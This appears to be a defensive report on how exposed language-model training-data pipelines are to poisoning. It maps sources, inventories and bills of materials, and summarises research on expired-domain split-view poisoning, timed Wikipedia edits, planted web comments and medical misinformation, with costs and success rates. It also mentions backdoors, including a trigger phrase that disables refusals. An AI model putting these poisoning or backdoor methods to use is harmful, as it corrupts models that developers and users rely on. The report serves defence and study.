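# Scoring the exposure of AI training data pipelines, and diversity and integrity metrics as early signs of poisoning risk

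## How training data is gathered and how it can be poisoned

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, on collections of text far too big for any staff to read. The training data pipeline is the sequence of steps from choosing sources to feeding the text into training. Much of the text comes from strangers, which makes data poisoning possible. Data poisoning means deliberately changing or adding training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The first known poisoning attack dates to 2006 and targeted software that wrote detection rules for computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

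### From source to model

The pipeline starts with a choice of sources. The European Union's AI Act requires every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the types of source the summary must cover: public datasets, private datasets, material scraped from websites, user data and synthetic data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, reports all of these, plus physical texts that the company acquired, and gives the amount of text as more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) does not require developers to disclose the exact mix of their sources, so the best figures on mixes come from open research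 projects.

Acquisition is the step in which the developer obtains the data. The largest share usually comes from a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves copies. The non-profit Common Crawl publishes such copies for anyone to use. According to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the June crawl ran from 2 to 18 June and captured 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million registered domains, including 479 million addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Common Crawl's November archive holds 2.2 billion pages. Some developers also run their own crawlers, such as Anthropic's ClaudeBot.

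Developers can also license data from publishers, buy private datasets from intermediaries, or download public datasets that others have gathered and put on hubs such as Hugging Face or GitHub. Contractors supply judgements on request. Anthropic describes this work in its September 2026 system card (a safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, where workers from data work platforms choose between competing answers and test the model with hostile requests. Synthetic data is material that another AI model produced. A developer's own users are also a source, since their chats can enter training if they permit it or send in feedback. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Supply Chain*, point out that this makes the user the supplier and the developer the customer.

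Cleaning and filtering then shrink the collection. *CuraWeb* (2026), a dataset drawn from twelve years of Common Crawl snapshots, went from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion after non-English pages and exact copies were removed. A blacklist of spam and adult sites reduced the total to 39.1 billion. Steps like these remove junk, but an original, fluent English page on a site with no bad reputation passes all of them, whatever its purpose. Hu and colleagues warn that attackers can easily get round rule-based cleaning, and can imitate the kind of document that automatic selection tools pick as most worth training on. Their paper collects these risks from earlier research without measuring them, so it doesn't show how often such attempts would work.

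Many developers rely on data cleaning done by others. The *OPEN-1B* (2026) project, which aimed to make every step of a training run auditable, used the datasets it downloaded with their existing quality filtering. It also did no deduplication of its own, so near-copies shared by two of its web datasets stayed in the training data.

Some data needs labels, which are the answers or descriptions the model should learn to produce. People or other models attach them. As Hu and colleagues note, careful human labellers leave errors even in simple image sets, and an attacker can fool a labelling model. Plain text for the first stage of training needs no labels, because the next word in the text serves as the answer.

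The developer then stores the finished files, sometimes for years. *CuraWeb*, released in 2026, includes snapshots from 2013. If someone altered a page for one week in 2014 and a crawler visited that week, the altered version could still reach a model today.

The next step is mixing, which sets how much each source contributes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the usual practice as weighting the mix toward curated sources such as Wikipedia and books. Open recipes suggest that this weighting may have little effect. In *OPEN-1B*, each source's share follows its size on disk, and web data makes up roughly 80%. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of experimental language models, uses the open corpus Dolma 3 Mix, whose weights are 76.07% for Common Crawl, 13.57% for scientific PDFs and 0.04% for English Wikipedia. Because encyclopedias are small, even a generous weighting would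 leave most of the tokens coming from the open web.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across the whole mix and picks up general patterns of language. Some developers then add a middle stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes "midtraining" on 100 billion selected tokens, of which 22.5% are high-quality web pages and 10.7% synthetic mathematics. Fine-tuning comes last and uses much smaller sets of example answers and human preferences to turn the model into an assistant. Because the later stages use less data, a document added there makes up a larger share of it. *SwaFlow* counts 6.35 trillion tokens in Dolma 3 Mix, so the same page would have more than 60 times the share in a mix of 100 billion tokens. Whether the outcome of poisoning depends on the share or the number of poisoned documents is a separate question.

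### What a poisoner may want

Vassilev and colleagues sort poisoning attacks by aim. The crudest aim is general degradation, which makes the model worse at everything until nobody can rely on it. Researchers showed this early on with spam filters. They wrote spam containing long runs of words from ordinary emails, so the filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to reject legitimate mail.

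To cause a targeted error, an attacker changes how the model behaves on only a few chosen inputs. For example, attackers submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, an online service that classifies malicious software, so that the service would misclassify that family.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted by poisoning, that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the first demonstration, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them. The trained classifier then gave the researchers' chosen label to pictures containing the patch. For a chatbot, the trigger can be a word or phrase. Vassilev and colleagues describe a possible trigger phrase that switches off the model's refusals.

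Poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance usually shows up in ordinary accuracy tests. The same tests can miss a targeted error because it affects so few inputs, and a backdoor stays hidden unless a tester happens to use its trigger. A developer who wants warning of either has good reason to inspect the data before training starts.

### Why acquisition matters most

An attacker needs access to the developer's systems, or help from an insider, to tamper with stored files, mixing weights or the model itself. Poisoning data at the acquisition stage requires neither, because the developer collects the data from outside sources. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), the founding study of the subject, builds on this point. In hundreds of earlier papers, researchers had assumed that an attacker could already write to the training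 set and studied the damage that would follow. Carlini and colleagues studied how an attacker could gain that ability. They assume that the attacker has little skill and little money, and knows only what the dataset's publisher has made public. They also assume that everyone who maintains, curates or downloads the data is honest.

Carlini and colleagues judged two ways of poisoning training data practical against datasets then in use. The first, split-view poisoning, exploits the way many image datasets are distributed. Their publishers release a list of web addresses with captions, because the image files are too bulky to redistribute or raise privacy and copyright problems. The content at those addresses can change after the list is published, and when a domain name expires, its next owner decides what later downloaders receive. A downloader may therefore get different content from what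 the compiler of the list saw at the same address. The second, frontrunning, targets snapshots, which are copies of a site such as Wikipedia made at intervals. If a malicious edit is live when the copy is made, it remains in the copy even after moderators revert it on the site.

Poisoning attacks may be rare. Vassilev and colleagues write that they are hard to mount in the real world because they require control over the training process, and list only a few documented cases. Besides VirusTotal, these are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company withdrew in 2016 after less than 24 hours of contact with users, and several campaigns in which attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. All three systems kept learning from new input after release, which gave attackers more opportunities than a model pretrained once on a fixed corpus would. Still, the attackers did not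 need to break into any of these systems, because they could supply material that the systems were already collecting.

Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset. An attack could have gone unnoticed, however, because a successful backdoor produces no symptoms until someone uses the trigger.

### Who handles the data

Several parties usually stand between the person who writes a page and the company that trains on it. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) distinguishes four roles. Data creators write, record or label the data. Data hosts store it and make it available. Data aggregators define a collection, often without storing any of it. Data users select collections and train models on them. One organisation can fill every role, as when a company trains a model on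 its own records. On the open web, different people fill the roles, and many of them do not know of each other.

A creator can rewrite an article or add a comment, and the host, which may be a social media platform or a code repository, will often pass it on without anyone reading it. A host can replace a file, delete it or let its domain lapse, while the aggregator's list goes on showing the same address. Neither creators nor hosts necessarily know that a dataset includes their material, so they have no particular reason to tell anyone about a change. Sheh and Geappen see this lack of visibility as the main way in which data users come to bear risk. (They also use the word frontrunning more loosely, for any impostor who gets past weak curation; Carlini and colleagues reserve it for edits timed to a snapshot.)

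An aggregator can add links, correct captions or loosen a filter between versions, and a user who downloads only the latest version has nothing to compare it with. Users also change the data. Dolma 3 Mix marks certain passages as duplicates for removal but does not state how to remove them, and *SwaFlow* left them in. This choice affects 14.3% of the web documents but only 1.63% of their text. *SwaFlow* discloses the choice, but if a company left the passages in without disclosing it, its customers would have no way to find out.

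Any of these changes can be innocent, since pages move, editors fix mistakes and publishers go out of business. These routine changes make a hostile one harder to pick out.

### An example corpus

An invented corpus of 10 million documents from four sources makes it possible to quantify such changes. A single developer is the data user for all four sources.

| Part of the example corpus (invented) | Documents | Share | Creators | Host | Aggregator |
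|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open web crawl: 600,000 sites, ten pages each | 6 million | 60% | Site owners and commenters | Many hosting companies | The crawl's operator |
| Licensed news archive | 2 million | 20% | Journalists | The publisher | The publisher |
| Encyclopedia snapshot | 1 million | 10% | Volunteer editors | The encyclopedia's operator | The encyclopedia's operator |
| Datasets on a public hub | 1 million | 10% | Often unknown | The hub | The people who upload the datasets |

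The proportions are not especially realistic. Common Crawl captured about 62 pages per registered domain in June 2026, and real sites vary enormously in size, while the invented ones all have ten pages. The encyclopedia's share is also far above Wikipedia's 0.04% share of Dolma 3 Mix. However, the round figures are easy to convert. One website holds 10 documents, or 0.0001% of the corpus, and 100 websites hold 1,000 documents, or 0.01%. The news publisher alone controls as many documents as 200,000 websites do, although a stranger would presumably find it much harder to change one of the publisher's documents.

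Whoever is responsible for a corpus like this needs to know how exposed each part is to outside changes, and which measurable changes in the corpus would warn of poisoning before a model is trained on the data.

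## What counts as a component of the data pipeline

A component is any source, tool, store, supplier or setting in the pipeline that someone can assess on its own. Its exposure is how much of its data an outsider could change, at what cost and in what period. A developer has to list the components before scoring their exposure, because anything missing from the list gets no score. Several organisations have published such lists since May 2025. Most of these lists would put all four sources of the example corpus under a single entry.

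### How the published lists divide the pipeline

*AI Data Security* (2025), published by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, contains a table of the security work and risks at six lifecycle stages: plan and design, collect and process data, build and use the model, verify and validate, deploy and use, and operate and monitor. The table lists problems in the data supply chain at every stage, and maliciously modified data at every stage except planning. The whole example corpus falls under "collect and process data", where the agencies recommend measures such as integrity checks, encryption, access controls and secure transfer. A developer could use the table to schedule security work, but it has no place to record how easily strangers can edit each source, which is far easier for an encyclopedia than for a licensed news archive.

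The Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS, divides the supply chain into four dimensions in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025): data, model, application and infrastructure. It says vulnerabilities may also exist in the software around the data, such as web crawlers, sorting tools, storage systems and training environments, and warns that one compromised software package could silently modify training data. Using this list, the developer of the example corpus would count the crawler and the file store as components, as well as the documents.

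*Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), a report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, lists seven data components: training data, testing data, models, model architectures, model weights (the numbers a model learns), application programming interfaces and software development kits. The last two are code that passes data into and out of models. Sherman wants policymakers to stop focusing on one kind of data at a time, as they did first with the quantity of training data and then with model weights. The list suits that purpose, but it is coarse for measuring exposure because all 10 million documents in the example corpus fall under "training data". Sherman also leaves out people, computing power and AI agents, and focuses more on data than on the activities that produce it, so the list has no entries for filtering or labelling.

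*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) offers the most useful division for exposure. Within data acquisition, it separates external data sources from ingestion software, the programs that fetch, route and store the data. Each external source is a separate dependency, so the example corpus gets four entries for its sources and further entries for the crawler and other tools. The ingestion software's settings matter too. For example, if a crawler gives up after one failed attempt, slow websites drop out of the corpus even though nobody has changed a page.

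| Item | NSA table | Coalition for Secure AI | Sherman | Cesarano and Monperrus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four sources of the example corpus | One stage | One dimension, data | One component, training data | Four external data sources |
| Crawler | No entry of its own | Named as a possible weak point | No entry | Ingestion software |
| Mixture weights | No entry | Named as a setting to record | No entry | No entry, though routing rules are similar |
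| Model used as a quality filter | No entry of its own | A data cleaning tool | Could count as a model | A preprocessing step |

Even four entries for sources may be too few. The web crawl covers 600,000 sites, and a single entry would combine sites whose domain names are about to expire with sites that have had the same owner for decades. Giving each site its own entry would make the list unmanageable, so a reasonable compromise is to split a source wherever outsiders' access differs. For the datasets on the public hub, a good start is to use the questions Sherman suggests asking about a university's data repository: did the university make the datasets itself, does it host them for others, and can third parties upload whatever they like?

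### Hard cases

Mixture weights, the shares set in the mixing step, belong on the list as a setting. They contain no documents for an outsider to change, so their own exposure is zero, but an assessor needs them to convert exposure in a source into exposure in the training mix. For example, if 1,000 of the 1 million hub documents are poisoned and the hub datasets make up 10% of the training mix, the poisoned documents make up 0.01% of it (assuming all documents are equally long). If the developer raises the hub datasets' share to 30%, the same documents make up 0.03%, although no file has changed. The Coalition for Secure AI gives an example mix of 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums, and wants developers to record such weights cryptographically to prevent manipulation.

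A model used as a quality filter scores documents and discards those with low scores. If a filter removes half of the 6 million web pages in the example corpus but keeps 1,000 poisoned ones, their share of the corpus rises from 0.01% to about 0.014%. This is a realistic concern because Hu and colleagues warn that attackers can imitate the documents such tools prefer. Outsiders may also have influenced the data the filter learned from. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish artifacts such as scripts, whose behaviour people can work out by reading them, from trained models, whose behaviour they can't. A rule that deletes pages under 50 words belongs to the first group, and a trained filter belongs to the second. The filter and its training data should therefore have separate entries.

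A labelling contractor supplies data in the form of labels and judgements. None of Sherman's seven components covers such contractors, although his advice to "know your supplier" would apply to them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) does have a category for third-party services, alongside data, models, software, and infrastructure and hardware, and it tells organisations to identify subcontractors too. Recording only the company's name may still not be detailed enough. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, the properties of a labelled dataset depend on the pool of annotators, the version of their instructions and the policy for settling disagreements. A contractor can replace most of its workers during a project under the same contract. The contractor's exposure depends on who can join the pool and how many labels each person supplies.

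A model writes synthetic data, but strangers may have written the text that model was trained on. Cesarano and Monperrus describe this dependency for distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student depends on both the teacher and the dataset used for the imitation. A developer who buys synthetic documents should therefore list the generating model as a component, along with whatever is known about its training data, which may be little if the model belongs to another company.

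The generating model can also change while its name stays the same. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Users had no public changelog and no way to select the earlier version. Two batches of synthetic documents bought three months apart could in effect come from different models, even if the developer recorded the same name for both.

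In a silent upstream change, a source changes but its version number doesn't. For example, a data vendor may alter its cleaning procedure, or a crawling service may change how it removes duplicates. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the effects enter the dataset unnoticed unless the developer's software records the state of the source when the data is acquired. Split-view poisoning relies on the same weakness.

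A component has to be identified by more than the name of its source. "Hub datasets" may mean different documents each month, so a developer needs a more specific description to assess, such as "Hub datasets, as downloaded on 3 March". Tools such as DVC and lakeFS let a developer freeze a snapshot and tie a training run to it. The developer can then tell later which copy went into training, but someone may have altered the source before the snapshot was taken.

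### Manifests and bills of materials

A list is of little use without records of what each entry contained. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a manifest, a structured record kept with the dataset, that covers:

- the data sources, with precise version identifiers
- their points of origin, such as web addresses, repositories or data brokers
- checksums and content hashes, which are short codes computed from the data that change if the data changes
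- the contents and usage statistics, including token counts
- the transformations applied to the raw data

For the encyclopedia in the example corpus, the manifest would list the snapshot's date, the address it came from, its checksum, the number of tokens in its 1 million documents and the cleaning steps. If the developer later learns of malicious edits on a certain day, the date shows whether the snapshot could contain them. The token count would help the developer notice if a source had suddenly doubled in size. The manifest would not cover who could edit the encyclopedia or how long an edit usually survives, so an assessor has to add this information to assess exposure.

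A bill of materials serves a similar purpose for a whole product. In ordinary software, it is a machine-readable list of components that a company can search to find which of its products contain a flawed package. Datasets need the same kind of record. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion image-text pairs, and recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus write that nobody could automate this because no software linked the dataset to the models derived from it. A developer who found poisoned data in a popular dataset would have the same problem.

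Governments published two sets of minimum elements for bills of materials in 2026. The first, published in May by the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), is specific to AI and has ten elements for datasets: name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependency relationship and licence. These elements cover several of the hard cases. Provenance can include how data was collected and labelled and how synthetic data was made, and the dependency relationship covers labelling and filtering tools. None of the elements is for mixture weights.

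Surprisingly, the G7 group gives models a version and a timestamp but gives datasets neither, although changes to datasets are harder to notice. The dataset hash only partly makes up for this, because if the dataset file is a list of web addresses, its hash stays the same when the pages at those addresses change. The elements are also voluntary, and the group writes that a bill of materials is not sufficient without security tools that use it.

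In July the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies updated the general rules for software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) applies to AI software but adds no elements for it. An SBOM may omit files that aren't code, though it may include configuration files that matter for security. A developer could therefore list the file with the mixture weights, omit all 10 million documents of the example corpus, and still follow the rules. CISA also expects a new SBOM with each software version or update, so a silent change in a data source wouldn't require one. SBOM authors should also state whether missing information is unknown to them or deliberately withheld, a rule that would work well for data. For the hub datasets, "creator unknown" is a useful entry because an assessor then knows where to look harder.

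CISA names SPDX and CycloneDX as the two widely used formats for such bills. Both can describe datasets. According to SPDX, a dataset bill could include names, versions, sources and licences. The Dataset profile, the part of SPDX 3.0.1 that handles datasets, can record how a dataset was prepared, its characteristics and how to access it. But SPDX's *Dataset* page lists only two conditions for conforming to the profile, and both concern licences. A buyer who asks for a conforming bill should therefore ask separately for origins and checksums.

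The SPDX format is still developing. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) presented the first release candidate of version 3.1 in February, with an updated Dataset profile and plans to capture more about provenance. A second candidate was due to follow. ISO (2026), the international standards organisation, put version 3.0 forward as a draft standard.

CycloneDX became a formal standard in December 2025, according to Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424*. In version 1.7, a model's description can refer to a training dataset listed as a separate component. CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* shows this with a dataset of recorded speech. This partly provides the link that was missing for LAION-5B, but only if the model's developer fills in the reference and lets others see the bill of materials. Cesarano and Monperrus doubt that companies will volunteer such information, since licences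 may forbid disclosure and openness may increase their legal liability.

### What lists from ordinary IT security leave out

Sherman compared the risks to AI data with established security practice and found that existing measures could handle many of them. Encryption makes stolen files harder to read, and access controls limit who can open or alter them. Poisoning was one of the exceptions. If an organisation scrapes a page that was already poisoned, these measures protect the poisoned copy without removing the poison. Integrity checks would catch only changes made after collection. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly notes that checksums do not cover changes made before the data was published. Sherman looks instead to methods that filter out poisoned examples before training.

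Ordinary IT security strongly shapes advice on AI data, as the NSA's ten recommended practices show. Only the first, to use reliable sources and track where data came from, deals directly with what a source supplies. Most of the rest, such as encryption, secure storage and secure deletion, concern data the organisation already holds. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies tell organisations to check datasets for malicious material before taking them in, and to consider requiring certificates from suppliers. But they ask for the check only "as much as possible", and a supplier can certify only that it knows of no compromises in its data.

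An IT security inventory normally starts with what an organisation owns or runs, such as servers, databases and user accounts. For the example corpus, it would include the machines that hold the 10 million documents but omit the 600,000 websites that supplied most of them. The developer could encrypt every file and restrict every account without reducing the number of documents that a stranger could have changed before collection. If the exposure score counted these controls, it would still improve.

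The developer's own systems still belong on the list. Anyone who can write to the storage can alter documents from all four sources at once, and the systems depend on too much software to take on trust. Cesarano and Monperrus measured a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems and found that it relied on 11,508 packages. Access controls and software checks are the right response to these risks. For the external sources, the list should instead record who can change the content before the developer collects it and how long a change has to last to end up in the corpus.

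## Exposure: how much of the data an outsider could change

Exposure covers only the changes that outsiders could make. An outsider is anyone without access to the developer's own systems, such as the owner of a website, a visitor who comments on it, or someone who buys its domain name after the owner stops paying for it.

Exposure, vulnerability, likelihood and impact can change separately, although people often use "exposure" to mean any of the other three. A vulnerability is a weakness that makes a change possible. Likelihood is the chance that someone will exploit the weakness in a given period, and impact is the harm if they do. In the example corpus, the encyclopedia is vulnerable because a snapshot includes edits nobody has reviewed. Its exposure is the number of articles a stranger could alter in time for the snapshot. The likelihood depends on whether anyone wants to alter them,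 and the impact depends on what the altered articles make the model do. A developer can measure exposure without guessing at anyone's motives, which is useful because too few attacks are known to support a good estimate of likelihood.

Google's *SAIF Risk Map*, which covers 15 AI risks, uses "exposed" differently. The term marks the components where security staff, systems or users can recognise or encounter a risk that is already present. For data poisoning, these are the filtering, training and evaluation steps, and the finished model when it behaves unexpectedly. Google uses "introduced" for the places where people could bring a risk in, which would include an encyclopedia that anyone can edit. Anyone who takes "exposed" to mean high exposure will therefore find the places to look for poison but miss the places where it enters. Google's usage is also a little inconsistent, because it describes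 model theft as exposed "if attackers target vulnerabilities in serving or storage systems", which sounds more like an attack than a chance to notice one.

### The units of exposure

An assessor can state exposure as a share of the data, a number of items, a cost, a length of time or the number of people who can change the data. Any of these can mislead on its own. A stranger can edit all 1 million encyclopedia articles in the example corpus for free, but moderators may undo an edit within minutes, so the article count and cost alone could overstate the exposure.

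Suppose that 0.5% of the 600,000 websites in the crawl have lapsed domain names, and that each name costs $10. These 3,000 sites hold only 0.3% of the corpus, or 30,000 documents, but a buyer would control them for at least a year. Buying them all would cost $30,000, and $1,000 would buy 100 sites with 1,000 documents, or 0.01% of the corpus. A useful statement of exposure combines cost, number of documents and time, as in "for $1,000, one person could change 1,000 documents at any time before the next crawl."

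The number of people who can add or change data is the crudest measure of exposure, but it is sometimes the only one available. It also helps with components that the public can't access. If a labelling contractor has 50 workers who supply equal numbers of labels, each worker controls 2% of the labels.

### Expired domains

Measurement of exposure began with work by Carlini and colleagues in 2022 and 2023. They started with split-view poisoning, in which an attacker changes the content at a web address on a dataset's published list. The attacker needs lasting control of the address, because a download could happen at any time, and can get it by buying an expired domain. In the image datasets they audited, the attacker could change the pictures but not the captions or labels, which are part of the published list.

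The researchers counted a domain as expired if four lookups all found no record of it in the Domain Name System, the internet's address book. They looked up every domain from two data centres far apart, in May 2022 and again in August. They counted an expired domain as buyable if at least one registrar offered it for sale in August 2022. They excluded domains that squatters already owned and were reselling, because buying those is often slow and expensive.

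Across the 13 datasets in the paper's table, expired domains hosted between 0.09% and 6.48% of the images. An attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of at least 0.01% to 0.61% of the images, depending on the dataset. The last column below converts those minimum shares into approximate numbers of images.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Images for $1,000 (at least) |
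|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 million | 0.09% | 0.01% | 35,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 million | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 million | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 million | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |

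Older lists tend to have a larger share of expired domains because their addresses have had longer to lapse. They are also much smaller, so measuring exposure by number of images instead of by share reverses the ranking, and FaceScrub and PubFig go from the most exposed datasets in the table to the least.

Even a new list of image URLs can be exposed. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on its release day, 30 August 2022, and found that $1,000 would already buy enough expired domains to control 0.1% of its images. Collecting the list had taken nearly a year, long enough for some of the earliest domains to expire.

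The paper's best-known estimate is that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M would have cost $60. It uses registrar prices from July 2023 and assumes that the attacker buys the domains with the most images per dollar first. That share is about 40,800 of the 408 million images, or roughly 680 per dollar. At $1,000 the average falls to about 200 per dollar, because the attacker has already bought the best bargains. The example corpus has no such bargains because every site has ten pages, which is why 0.01% of it costs $1,000.

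A purchase affects only people who download the images afterwards. Someone who saved LAION-400M in 2021 had nothing to fear from a domain that changed hands in 2023. To find out how many people were still downloading, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests for a year. (They answered each image request with an error message, so they poisoned nothing.)

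The researchers' six domains received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from ordinary crawlers. The researchers therefore counted a computer as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses on those domains, including at least one on each domain. At least half of the computer's requests to the domains also had to be for that dataset. By this test, each of the nine datasets with published figures had between 2 and 29 downloads a month, and an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in all. The true numbers were probably higher, because the test misses people who spread a download over several computers or take only part of a dataset.

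The researchers also tested whether controlling a few images could affect a model. They picked captions in LAION-400M whose images an attacker could have replaced for $1,000 in total, put 1,000 altered images (0.00025% of the dataset) into their own copy, and trained a model that matches pictures to text. The attack worked 60% of the time when the aim was to make the model misclassify a particular picture, and more than 90% of the time when the aim was to make a safety filter label a particular picture as unsafe.

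The 40,800 images available for $60 are about 40 times as many as this test used. However, $60 buys whatever images the cheapest domains host, while the test needed images with suitable captions, for which the researchers budgeted $1,000. The comparison also assumes that the number of poisoned images matters more than their share of the data. Still, the exposure was clearly large enough for an attack on this kind of model. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had carried out such an attack and found none.

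### Edits that last minutes

On Wikipedia, exposure depends mainly on timing. Carlini and colleagues found that about half of reversions came within five minutes of the edit. An edit made at a random moment therefore has little chance of being live when Wikipedia takes its snapshot.

In frontrunning, the attacker edits an article just before the snapshot reaches it, so success depends much less on luck. An edit made too late misses the snapshot, and moderators will probably revert one made too early.

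English Wikipedia made snapshots twice a month, and each took nearly a day. By studying earlier snapshots, the researchers could predict when most articles would be copied to within about 30 minutes. They knew the true times only to within a similar margin, so they assumed that an attacker could get within an hour on average. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour. Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the attacker's timing, they estimated that at least 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the snapshot. They made no edits and relied on 18 months of edit history ending in June 2022.

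The same method gave estimates from 0.95% to 25.3% for other languages, and 22 of the 35 other editions were easier to poison than the English one. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so the timing is easier to predict.

The 6.5% is useful as a success rate of about one edit in 15. One person could not poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, because that would require an edit to every article, and Wikipedia's rate limits and bans would stop the attacker long before then. To get 1,000 altered articles into the encyclopedia snapshot of the example corpus, a poisoner would need to make about 15,400 edits in roughly a day, which administrators would probably notice.

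A different snapshot schedule could reduce exposure without restricting who can edit the articles. By one calculation, copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of them, because moderators take an average of 2.5 hours, about a tenth of the day, to deal with vandalism. The estimate assumes that attackers don't restore their edits after moderators remove them.

### Exposure by topic

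A single figure for a whole corpus can hide large differences between topics. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines medicine in The Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources that many developers have used to train language models. The paper classes a source as "vulnerable" if a new copy collected today could include misinformation that strangers had added without facing peer review, expert checks or similarly strict moderation. It classes the rest as "stable".

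Seven sources were vulnerable: Common Crawl, a second web crawl named OpenWebText, GitHub, Hacker News, Stack Exchange, and two sets of subtitles. The 15 stable sources included medical papers from PubMed, European Parliament documents and patents. Some of these labels are debatable. Alber and colleagues labeled Wikipedia stable because of its reputation for moderation, but conceded that a well-timed edit could still get into a snapshot. With only two labels, they could not record that anyone can edit a source but that the edits usually don't last long.

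They then searched The Pile for 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and found more than 14 million references in about 4.5% of the documents, according to the technology news site TechSpot. Most came from PubMed, a large medical archive that outsiders can't easily write to. But the vulnerable sources, which outsiders can write to, supplied 27.4% of the medical concepts, according to a summary by the company AMPLYFI.

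The figures would differ for other topics. Text on patent law presumably comes mostly from the stable sources, and advice on a new programming tool mostly from GitHub and Stack Exchange. The amount of text on a topic also matters. Suppose the example corpus has 20,000 documents about diabetes and 500 about a rare disease, and a poisoner adds 1,000 documents on one of them. The added documents would make up about 0.01% of the corpus either way, but less than 5% of the documents on diabetes and two-thirds of those on the rare disease.

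Alber and colleagues also measured the effect of poisoned medical text by training language models on The Pile with some of the text replaced by false medical articles written by GPT-3.5. For models with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), the false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the tokens. For models with 4 billion parameters, trained on about 105 billion tokens, they made up 0.1% or 0.001%.

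Replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation, the smallest dose, led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content, according to the researchers quoted by Tangermann in *Poison the AI Well*. They needed 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

Alber and colleagues found that the poisoned models matched clean ones on the public benchmarks that developers routinely use for medical models. Those benchmarks consist of questions with fixed answers, whereas the researchers found the harm by reading hundreds of passages that the models had written freely. They tried cautious instructions, relevant PubMed abstracts and further training on 16,407 medical questions and answers, but none of these significantly reduced harmful output. Checking the output against a database of medical relationships caught 91.9% of harmful passages, although about a fifth of the flagged passages were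 harmless.

The $5 pays only for writing the articles, which the researchers placed directly in the training data. A real attacker would also have to get them onto pages that a crawler visits and past the developer's filters. By contrast, Carlini and colleagues' $60 pays for web addresses but leaves out the cost of making the poisoned images.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, followed text from the web page to the final dataset. They studied comments, which let strangers add text to pages they don't own. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

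P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is captured) × P(page passes the filters)

They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive and detected comment platforms on 3.4% of them. To estimate how often a planted comment would survive processing, they replaced real comments in saved pages with short invented ones, averaging 37.5 words, and extracted the text with a standard tool, which kept 71.9% of the comments. They then ran the pages through filters from the open Dolma 3 pipeline. Rule-based filters passed 28.8% of pages, a language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of the rest. Together, the filters passed about 5.5% of pages. The product of the three rates, 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, is about 0.13%, which is roughly twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 by number of documents.

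The figure is an average over all pages, including the great majority that have no comments. On pages that do have them, about one comment in 25 would reach the final data. The figure also counts a document as affected even if a stranger wrote only 37 words of it, so the share of text affected is much smaller. Some sites require an account or delete suspicious comments, which would lower the exposure. But a search for known comment platforms will probably miss sites that built their own, and the figure leaves out every other route, such as expired domains.

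Graf and colleagues found that the main content of automatically placed adverts does not appear in the plain text that crawlers produce. Buying adverts on other people's pages is therefore not a useful way for outsiders to add text to training data. An assessor who looked at the pages in a browser would overestimate the exposure because they would count the adverts.

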